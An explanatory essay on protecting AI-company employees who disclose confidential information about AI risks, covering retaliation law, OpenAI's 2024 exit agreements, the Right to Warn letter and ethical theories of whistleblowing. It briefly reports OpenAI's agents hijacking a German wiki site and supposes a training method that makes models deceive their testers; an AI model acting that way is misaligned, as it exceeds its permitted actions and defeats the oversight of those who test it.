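# Sharing Confidential Information to Warn of AI Risks, and Protection against Retaliation

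## What it means to warn with confidential information

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by an insider to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. At companies that develop advanced AI models, the insiders are mostly engineers and safety researchers. They may worry that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that their employer is misdescribing its safety tests. The evidence is usually in documents that the employee has promised to keep secret, so a warning that includes proof tends to break that promise or come close to it. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have passed laws against retaliation, which is any penalty an employer imposes because of a report, and some AI companies have promised not to retaliate. How much these laws and company promises help an employee depends largely on what she discloses and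 to whom.

### Why insiders matter

The developer of a frontier model knows things about it that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how it behaved in tests before release, how easily users get around its safeguards, and what happened when something went wrong. US law requires the company to disclose little of this. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, review the tools that could inform a government (pre-release evaluations, third-party audits, registration, and reports of adverse events) and observe that the US has mostly not made them mandatory. The gap has narrowed somewhat since they wrote, because California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to disclose some safety information.

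Companies also largely choose when to disclose incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, recalls that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards. Outsiders could discover the incident because the agents had acted on somebody else's website. They can't see a bad test result in an internal log, so an employee may be the only person who could reveal it.

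Figures on how much insiders contribute to uncovering wrongdoing come from other industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits whistleblower protections with uncovering 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The guide comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection. The comparison is at best suggestive for AI, because fraud has a legal definition and leaves a trail in the accounts. The figures also do not show how many whistleblowers would have stayed silent without legal protection.

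### Four kinds of speech

An employee who talks about AI risk may be doing one of four things, and contracts and courts treat them very differently.

An employee can warn of a risk without revealing anything confidential, for example by saying that her employer is moving too fast or by pointing out a flaw in a published safety report. A non-disparagement agreement, which is a contract not to criticise the company even with true and public facts, can still forbid such a warning, and an employer's displeasure can deter it. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gives the example of a firm that fires an employee for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information.

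Someone who warns of AI risks may disclose confidential information, meaning anything non-public that she has agreed or has a duty to keep secret. This includes internal emails, minutes and memos as well as technical work. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines a company whose staff say openly among themselves that they do not care whether its systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeats this outside the company breaches her confidentiality agreement, even though she reveals nothing about how the technology works. Much of the evidence of misconduct is likely to embarrass the company without helping its rivals.

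Trade secrets are one kind of confidential information. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank LawAI, defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the obvious example. LawAI wants stronger whistleblower law, but it agrees with companies that if a statute protected every disclosure about frontier models, a rival could obtain weights and algorithms by hiring one person with access to them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research.

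Some information is dangerous regardless of who owns it. LawAI warns that an overbroad law could protect the publication of details that help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Saunders's scheme sorts information by whether it is public and whether it gives a competitive advantage, but it also needs a separate category for dangerous information. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin may be very useful to a poisoner even if it gives competitors no advantage. Such a prompt does little harm in a regulator's secure files, but a lot if a newspaper publishes it. An employee can often report that a test went badly without passing on the prompts.

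### Whom an employee can tell

The nearest person she can warn is her manager. The information then stays inside the company, and in California state law protects the conversation if it concerns a breach of law. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as protecting reports to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. Safety researchers are employed to find problems, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may therefore argue that researchers who reported one internally were "merely doing their job" and not whistleblowing.

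Employees can also go above their manager to the board or, at many companies, to an anonymous line. How well a line works depends largely on who answers it. Saunders describes a bad one, a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and can bury whatever might embarrass the company. Even when a line works, the person who used it may later be fired, as happened in *Lawson*. Wallen Lawson, a territory manager for the paint maker PPG, complained twice to its ethics hotline that his supervisor had ordered him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that a retailer would have to sell it at a deep discount. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop. The same supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson, who was also missing his sales targets, and some months later recommended that PPG fire him, which it did.

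A regulator can do more, since it may be able to compel answers and can receive secrets without spreading them. LawAI explains that since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The requirement of a suspected violation, which section 1102.5 shares, matters a great deal in AI because many dangers break no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results. They considered it "highly uncertain" whether this would be illegal under the law of mid-2025, and doubted that an employee fired for telling an agency would have any remedy. Ganz and Koch also worry that an agency without technical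 staff cannot judge what it receives.

Employees may also turn to independent evaluators, outside organisations such as METR that examine AI companies' models or safety practices. These evaluators have expertise that agencies may lack. Saunders hopes that such a body could keep the details secret and still announce that it had received several worrying reports. An employee who goes to one on her own initiative has little legal support. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says that he knows of no law that protects disclosure to external AI safety organisations, and that "it probably shouldn't be" protected. His view carries some weight because he is a lawyer who has argued for stronger protection elsewhere. It is also easy to dispute whether contact was authorised. In October 2026, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed said that talking to METR had been his job, according to The Indian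 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

The press and the public come last because publication reaches everyone, including people who would misuse the information, and can't be undone. Even Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American lawmakers protect it, because they say this would be "unprecedented in the US". They may be overstating this, because LawAI describes an Illinois statute and the law for federal employees as covering disclosures to a relatively wide range of recipients. But Bullock says the existing statute does not cover disclosures to journalists by employees of private AI companies in California.

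### How companies enforce silence

Companies usually protect confidential information with a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal it. Employees sign it with the rest of their hiring paperwork, and few would turn down a job over it. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, because the public interest outweighs the contract. LawAI objects that nobody can be sure of this beforehand, so a clause that would fail in court may still keep people quiet. A cautious legal department that drafts as broadly as it can will have the same effect, even if the company doesn't intend to silence anyone. Disclosing trade secrets is riskier, since wrongful disclosure can lead to a criminal charge as well as a lawsuit.

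Money strengthens the contract, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or similar rights. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it from equity, or very roughly $245,000 to $317,000. A company that can cancel a former employee's equity, or stop her from selling it, can still put pressure on her after she leaves. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers did this by requiring departing staff to promise silence or give up their vested equity, the part they had already earned.

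Most US employment is at will, so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. No general federal statute forbids private employers from dismissing workers for whistleblowing. Congress has protected whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and states have added their own laws. Where no statute applies, judges in many states will still hold a dismissal unlawful if it violates a clearly established public policy, such as public safety. LawAI notes that it is hard to predict whether a given court will do so, even with a lawyer's help.

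For employees who are not US citizens, dismissal can also threaten their right to stay in the country. Ganz and Koch point out that this makes it harder for them to pursue a claim just when they need to.

Penalties can be much smaller than this. The US Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles complaints under many federal whistleblower laws, counts as retaliation any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. OSHA's *Retaliation* lists firing, demotion and blacklisting, but also mockery, isolation, false accusations of poor performance and threats to call the immigration authorities. In its example, a worker tells her employer that she has reported a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refuses to let her swap a shift, though her colleagues still can.

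### How a retaliation claim runs

An employee who suffers one of these penalties has to show that it is connected to her report. Many US statutes use the contributing-factor test for this, or something close to it. A claim based on that test and the elements in OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) goes roughly as follows.

1. The employee shows that she did something the statute protects. For a report, this depends on its content, its recipient and her belief. Under the usual standard of reasonable belief she may turn out to be wrong, provided that a comparable person could have believed the same.
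2. She shows that someone who made or influenced the decision knew or suspected what she had done.
3. She shows that the employer took an adverse action against her.
4. She shows that her report contributed to that action. It need not have been the main reason. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not.
5. The burden then passes to the employer, who must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

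The older test, which some California courts kept using until *Lawson*, is harder for employees to meet. The employer only has to give a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. Lawson lost at that step in the trial court because PPG could cite his poor performance. Kruger, writing for the California Supreme Court, held that the contributing-factor test governs claims under section 1102.5. Under that test, an employee can meet her burden even if legitimate reasons also played a part.

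A railway case shows most clearly how the last two steps can favor opposite sides. In *Parker v. BNSF Railway Company*, Judge Graber (2025) wrote for a federal appeals court about the firing of Curtis Rookaird, a conductor. On one shift in February 2010, his crew tested the air brakes on a line of railcars. The test took 20 to 40 minutes, and a manager thought it unnecessary. Supervisors found the crew slow and sent it home. Rookaird recorded the wrong finishing time, left his timesheet unsigned, argued with a colleague and ignored two orders to leave. BNSF fired him for inefficiency, dishonesty and insubordination. Rookaird's side won the fourth step because the brake test caused some of the delay and so contributed to his dismissal. But two crewmates who took part in the same test, signed out properly and went home kept their jobs. The trial judge concluded that BNSF would have fired Rookaird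 even without the brake test. The appeals court upheld that decision but stressed that another factfinder could have decided the opposite.

An employee who breaks a data-handling rule while collecting or passing on documents as evidence may give her employer the kind of separate reason to dismiss her that BNSF had. Graber notes that the employer must still prove that it *would* have dismissed her for the violation, not just that it *could* have.

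Courts differ on whether an employee must prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who sues under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, need only prove that the employer treated her worse because of her report. The Court took retaliatory intent to mean something like animus, which she does not have to prove. Two years earlier, Kruger had written in *Lawson* that liability in California does require retaliatory intent. Timing may help a California employee show it. Ganz and Koch cite a state law, SB 497, under which a penalty within 90 days of a protected act is presumed to be retaliation.

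OSHA gives an employee 30 days to complain of retaliation under one federal statute, 90 under another and 180 under a third. The aviation law on OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* page gives the Labor Department 60 days to investigate. If the department finds reasonable cause, it orders reinstatement with back pay and damages, and the employer's objections do not suspend the reinstatement. Litigation can take far longer. Rookaird sued in 2014 and won before a jury in 2016. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2018, and he died before the second trial. *High Court Skips Ex-BNSF Conductor's Retaliation Suit* (Hoff, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, more than fifteen years after he was fired.

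### The omitted-test example

An invented case makes it easier to compare the laws and policies. An employee of an AI developer in California learns that her company's published safety report leaves out a test in which the model showed a dangerous capability. She has a management memo, which is confidential but contains no trade secret. She also has the test logs, which are confidential too, and parts of them may be dangerous in themselves because they record how the testers drew out the capability. Finally, she has a description of the model's design, which is a trade secret. She could go to her manager, the board, an anonymous reporting line, a regulator, an independent evaluator such as METR, or a journalist.

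## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an additional agreement. An employee who resigned so that she could speak about a test left out of a safety report could therefore end up less free to speak than she had been on the staff.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Kelsey Piper of Vox first described the agreement publicly on 17 May 2024. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, she writes that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. A departing employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

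Companies usually pay extra severance for a departing employee's silence, as one participant pointed out in a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c. OpenAI offered nothing extra for signing its exit agreement and only let employees keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

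Vox published many of the documents on 22 May. OpenAI had told departing employees that they must sign a general release of claims within 60 days to keep their equity, and the release included the ban on criticism. In at least two cases the company set a deadline of seven days and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One man found a lawyer anyway and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company arranges so that staff can sell their shares. He would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it. This threat let OpenAI pressure a former employee and still say truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

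### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer believed the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a statement published that June, which Zvi reproduces in the newsletter post *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign its exit agreement. After he and his wife thought hard about it, he told the company he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical.

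Kokotajlo valued his equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. TIME later put it at about $2 million. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, and Kokotajlo wrote in simeon_c's discussion that he was unsure how to value his. He guessed that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth, and he was prepared to lose them all. He apparently kept them, since OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement.

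When he refused to sign the exit papers, he believed he was giving up the money, and he did not yet have anything particular to say. He explained in the same discussion that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later. He also pointed out that the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say. His refusal preserved his right to give opinions and comment on public facts, but it did not give him a right to pass on an internal memo.

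Other participants disagreed about which kind of agreement does more harm. One, who had signed several of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, thought them reasonable because they leave people free to discuss what they learn elsewhere. He objected much more to secret non-disparagement agreements, since others may take a former employee's silence as a good sign. Another found that former full-time OpenAI employees were so unsure of what they could legally say that they shared almost nothing about the company. This is anecdotal, but it fits LawAI's point that a clause can keep people quiet even if it may be invalid.

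### OpenAI's reversal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Four days later Vox published incorporation papers, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company wide power over former employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov's declaration is not neutral evidence, because he had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and it accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

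Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel any vested equity, even for people who had never signed the agreements, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson said OpenAI would also drop those terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

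The exception covers people whom OpenAI had promised not to criticise in return. They were probably few and senior, so some of the best-informed former employees were probably still under the ban. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

The promise also largely failed to address the tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But it did not promise to treat its critics the same way. Saunders complained that the company had still not said whether people who disparaged it might be barred from ever selling. Bullock and Arnold add that the law had not changed, so any other AI company could still ask its staff to sign the same terms.

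### The complaint to the SEC

That summer the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received a complaint about OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter sent to the SEC's chair on 1 July on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, which referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed. They wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking about the risks of its technology. They also wanted the SEC to enforce its own rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. The main one, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a report to the SEC about a possible securities violation.

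The complainants chose a claim that did not require them to show that any AI model was dangerous or that OpenAI had broken any law about AI. They could rely on the wording of the agreements OpenAI had drafted. But the rule protects reports to the SEC about securities, and most warnings about AI are about other things.

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, obtained a copy of the letter. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and gave him two weeks to answer. He asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had allowed it each time, which suggests he believed staff had needed the company's permission. Whistleblowers Blog reported that five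 senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat, had also asked Altman about the employee agreements after employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model.

### The letter of 4 June

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to the whole AI industry, was published between OpenAI's reversal and the SEC complaint. Its thirteen signatories were eleven current or former OpenAI employees, one current Google DeepMind employee and one former one. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that current employees feared retaliation.

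The signatories accuse no company by name. Neel Nanda, the one current Google DeepMind employee among them, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The signatories argue that employees could tell the public what AI companies keep to themselves, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They also argue that whistleblower law offers little protection when a risk involves nothing illegal.

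They therefore asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Saunders, one of the signatories, later explained which information he thought each should cover.

| Principle | What the company would promise | Information covered, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to forbid risk-related criticism, or punish it through vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions |
| 2 | To provide an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
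| 3 | To support open criticism, including concerns raised with the public | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| 4 | Not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed" | All confidential information related to a concern |

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle for most of its departing employees. To illustrate the anonymous process, Saunders imagines a company called AICorp, where a report goes at the same time to every director, to an official at a relevant regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and to a technically trained person at a government body with expertise but no regulatory power. The company's leaders therefore cannot quietly suppress the report. An employee could also abuse the process, for instance by filling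 the form with unrelated trade secrets in the hope that they leak.

His example of open criticism is a company that invites staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all". The invitation would be worthless if the company quietly reprimanded everyone who wrote something negative. An employee who used it to complain about her manager would also be misunderstanding its purpose.

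### When an employee may go public

Zvi thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted that companies would achieve a culture of open criticism. He wrote that the fourth "is asking a lot". Under it, a company would not punish someone who had made its secrets public. Whether a company could reasonably agree depends on the conditions attached, most of which the signatories left vague.

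It is unclear what the fourth principle adds. The promise of open criticism already covers taking confidential information to the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected. In the omitted-test example, the management memo contains no trade secret, so the employee could apparently give it to a journalist immediately. But the signatories concede that once an adequate process exists, concerns should go through it first. She would have to report the memo through that process and wait if this applies to every concern, but not if it applies only to the trade secrets that the fourth principle adds. Saunders seems to favour the second reading. His example of misuse is an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. He does not discuss whether the rant would have been acceptable without the intellectual property.

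The signatories want a process that takes concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and keeps the person raising them anonymous. A hotline that reports only to the company's own managers would not meet this standard, however well they run it. Where no regulator exists or has the expertise, Saunders wants an independent body to monitor the concerns. He says the company must not give that body any incentive to play problems down, and the body must protect any confidential information it receives. Neither he nor the letter explains who would choose the body or pay for it, though one that depends on the company for its income would hardly qualify.

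Anonymity is also harder to guarantee than the signatories suggest. If only a handful of people have seen the test logs, the company can guess who reported them, however secure the reporting form is. Whoever receives the report would also need a way to reply without knowing who sent it.

The letter does not specify who decides that the reporting process has failed, or set a deadline. Saunders gives an example in which AICorp's policy allows the company 30 days to tell an employee how it will address her concern. An employee called Eve reports something and hears nothing for 30 days. Saunders approves of her then talking to a journalist while sharing as little confidential information as possible.

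The example is clear because anyone can verify that the company stayed silent. Suppose instead that the company tells Eve on day 29 that it will review its reporting standards next year. It has now told her how it will address the concern, but the misleading safety report is still online. If any reply counts as success, a company can always pass the test by sending one, but requiring a good reply means that somebody has to judge it. The board and the regulator might also both investigate and conclude in good faith that Eve is mistaken. Saunders writes that companies should not retaliate against people who go public "claiming the process has failed". That wording protects Eve if she makes the claim, whether or not it is true. Thirty days can also be too long when the company plans to release the model in two weeks, and the signatories provide no exception for emergencies.

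The signatories accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". How much is necessary depends on what the disclosure is for. The employee in the omitted-test example can raise the alarm by saying, in one sentence, that the safety report leaves out a test that showed a dangerous capability. If the company denies it, she may need the memo to be believed. A journalist can read the memo to check her story without printing it, although the employee then has to trust the journalist. Outside experts would need at least part of the logs to judge how serious the result was. Newspaper readers would not need the logs, and nobody needs the model's design.

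Much depends on this limit, because Saunders lets the fourth principle cover all confidential information related to a concern. Read literally, that includes even the dangerous parts of the test logs. A company that adopted the principle would be wise to exclude such material explicitly instead of relying on each employee to judge what is necessary.

Until a company sets up an adequate process, the signatories say, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". On a narrow reading, employees may say publicly what worries them but may not release the confidential evidence for it. The word "retain" fits this reading, because people with confidentiality agreements had no freedom to publish that evidence. However, the sentence comes at the end of a principle about sharing confidential information, so the signatories probably meant more than that. On the broader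 reading, an employee could go straight to the press with whatever evidence her warning required. That would give companies a strong reason to build a process quickly, but until they did, there would be very little to limit what employees published.

### Objections to the fourth principle

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories that they were making a serious error, in an argument quoted by Zvi. Achiam agreed that the field needed some kind of whistleblower protection, but thought that disclosing confidential information from frontier AI companies could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He wrote that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgement, and that a right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough.

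"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration for a company with an adequate process, since the employee has to use the process first and then disclose no more than necessary. It is closer to the truth for a company without one. Achiam is also right that the employee would judge whether the process had failed. Saunders answers for the signatories that companies have an incentive to design their processes and draw the boundaries of confidentiality to keep everything quiet. He argues that if the process is fair and responsive, nobody should ever need the fallback. The companies' incentive is a good reason not to let them decide whether the process has failed, but it does not follow that each employee should decide.

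Whistleblower law partly solves this problem by letting the employee act on her own judgement and having a court decide afterwards whether her belief was reasonable. The letter's fourth principle has no such standard and names nobody to apply one. A company could add both, for example by promising not to retaliate if an independent arbitrator finds that the employee reasonably believed the process had failed. That would meet much of Achiam's objection about private judgement, but it would not prevent the harm from material that is damaging as soon as it is public.

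Achiam's alternative also has a weakness. With a right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material, the employee in the omitted-test example could say that she distrusts her company's safety reports but not why, and the company could simply disagree.

He also feared for the trust between companies and their safety staff. He argued that people who worried about catastrophic risk had always been free to say so in public, and that company leaders had supported them as long as they did not share confidential information. If staff began to share it, companies might tell safety researchers less or stop hiring them. Zvi takes the worry about hiring seriously but doubts that staff were free to say anything that wasn't confidential. OpenAI's exit agreements support his doubt, at least for former staff, because they forbade even criticism that revealed nothing confidential. Zvi also points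 to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who says that OpenAI fired him after he shared a memo about poor security with the board.

The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. The signatories' principle on open criticism protects trade secrets, but on Saunders's reading the protection ends once other processes have failed. An employee who believes that a new training method makes models deceive their testers may be unable to explain the danger without describing the method, and a competitor who reads her account can copy it. The signatories offer the company only the employee's duty to avoid unnecessary disclosure and the chance to prevent the situation by running a good process. Neither helps a company that has run such a process and still loses a secret to an employee who was wrong.

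Zvi would rather keep the rule against disclosure and accept that an employee may have to break it in an extreme case. The employee would face the consequences, though others could choose to reduce them afterwards. Zvi calls this a duty to warn rather than a right to warn, and admits that he would like something better. His approach protects trade secrets more firmly than the letter's proposal does, but it exposes the employee to punishment even when she turns out to be right.

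### How OpenAI and others responded

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles in its reply. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also told the New York Times, according to the NZ Herald, that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. A Google spokesperson declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, later adopted whistleblowing policies.

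Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, told Gazetteer SF that he was considering "every legal option", including a lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he was representing 15 former employees, up from 10 a week earlier.

Lawmakers took up the signatories' complaint that existing law protects too few reports of danger. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, notes that California has since protected some reports of catastrophic AI risk, and that a federal bill introduced by Grassley would go further. The signatories also wanted protection for disclosures to the press, which the California law does not provide. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, observe that it probably would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either, and they call its limits on who may receive a report sensible.

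## When is breaking confidentiality justified?

The fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter would stop companies from punishing employees who publish confidential information as a last resort. Philosophers have argued since around 1980 about the separate question of whether such an employee does anything wrong, mostly with engineers and civil servants in mind. Some justify a disclosure by the harm it prevents, while others look at the employee's own part in the wrongdoing or at the public's interest in knowing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes three kinds of recipient, and disclosure to the public raises the most ethical questions.

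### What a promise of secrecy is worth

Many business ethicists assume that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their employer some loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that others regard employment as an exchange of money for labour that creates no such duty. The dispute matters less where the information is confidential, because an employee who signs a non-disclosure agreement makes a promise that binds her even if she feels no loyalty. Her colleagues also rely on that promise when they write frankly to one another.

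The weight of a confidentiality promise depends partly on how the company obtained it. A researcher who accepts confidentiality when she takes a well-paid job knows roughly what she is agreeing to. OpenAI's departing staff had to promise silence or risk losing equity they had already earned, which is closer to a promise made under threat. Even a freely given promise has limits. Hardly anyone would say that an engineer who promised to protect her firm's secrets must keep quiet while its product kills people, but people disagree about how far that exception extends.

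### Serious harm and last resort

Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces a rule of thumb for workers in large corporations from the business ethicist Richard De George. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if the product will do "serious and considerable" harm and she has told her superiors. If their response does not satisfy her, she must also exhaust the company's internal channels, up to the board of directors, before going public.

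De George thinks she has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* gives a later wording that covers harm from a firm's policies as well as its products, so a policy of leaving bad results out of safety reports could count.

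The conditions for a duty are stricter because whistleblowers often suffer, and morality does not usually require huge sacrifices for strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator. Theranos's lawyers pursued him and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. De George does not require anyone to make such a sacrifice if the disclosure will probably achieve nothing.

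His rule requires documented evidence before an engineer has a duty to go public, but not before she is permitted to. Read literally, it lets her go public with little more than a hunch, as long as the harm she fears is grave and the board has turned her down. That may be tolerable if she is only giving an opinion about a car, but it is far too permissive if she is about to publish files that other people could misuse.

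In another respect the rule is too strict, because taking a concern all the way to a board can take weeks. The philosopher Sissela Bok leaves more room for emergencies in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980). She describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. In doing so they dissent, breach loyalty and accuse particular people. Because they dissent, they must get their facts right, and before they breach loyalty, they must look for other remedies. They must also be fair to the people they accuse, a duty that would not arise if they only raised a general alarm about an industry.

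Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* quotes Bok's view that whistleblowing must remain "a last alternative" because of its destructive side effects. But Bok lets employees bypass the ordinary channels if those channels do not fit the problem, if there is no time to use them, or if the institution is so corrupt that it would silence the employees first. An employee who learns of a concealed test two days before a model's release could bypass them for lack of time. Under De George's rule, the employee would apparently have to wait for the board.

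### Complicity

Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that too many real cases contradict the harm-prevention account, which he calls the standard theory. Whistleblowers bear heavy burdens, although under the theory their duty should not require too much sacrifice. They often reveal wrongs that do no obvious harm. They frequently fail to prevent any harm, yet people still think they were right to speak.

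Davis proposes that the employee speaks mainly to avoid being part of the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his later work, she must blow the whistle when she believes her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Her chance of success matters much less in Davis's view than in De George's.

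The two accounts differ on whether an employee's part in the wrongdoing matters. In the omitted-test example, a researcher who ran the AI company's tests and helped to write the report has contributed to a deception, so Davis would probably say that she has a duty to reveal it. An accountant at the same company who comes across the management memo by chance has contributed little or nothing, so on Davis's account she probably has no such duty. On De George's account, the two employees are in the same position, apart from the quality of their evidence, because the public faces the same danger whoever speaks.

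Davis's account also applies only to people who still work for the organisation. Many philosophers find this counterintuitive, because it excludes Edward Snowden, the former contractor who revealed US surveillance programmes, and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings after he left OpenAI would not count as whistleblowing either. The exclusion is less of a problem if Davis is explaining only when an employee has a duty to speak. Someone who has resigned may still be free to speak to prevent harm.

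### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. He had found that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints stiffened in cold weather and could fail. According to the blog post *Ethics Hero Emeritus Roger Boisjoly 1938 2012* (Ethics Alarms, 2012), he warned his superiors in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before the shuttle Challenger's last flight. In *Roger Boisjoly*, Boisjoly (1987) recalls a request to soften the urgency of the problem and his frustration at how little support management gave him.

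The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers tried in a teleconference to stop it because severe cold was forecast. The company's managers left the call to confer privately and decided in favour of launching without restrictions. In the Online Ethics Center's *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly says the managers made an unethical decision in that private discussion. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

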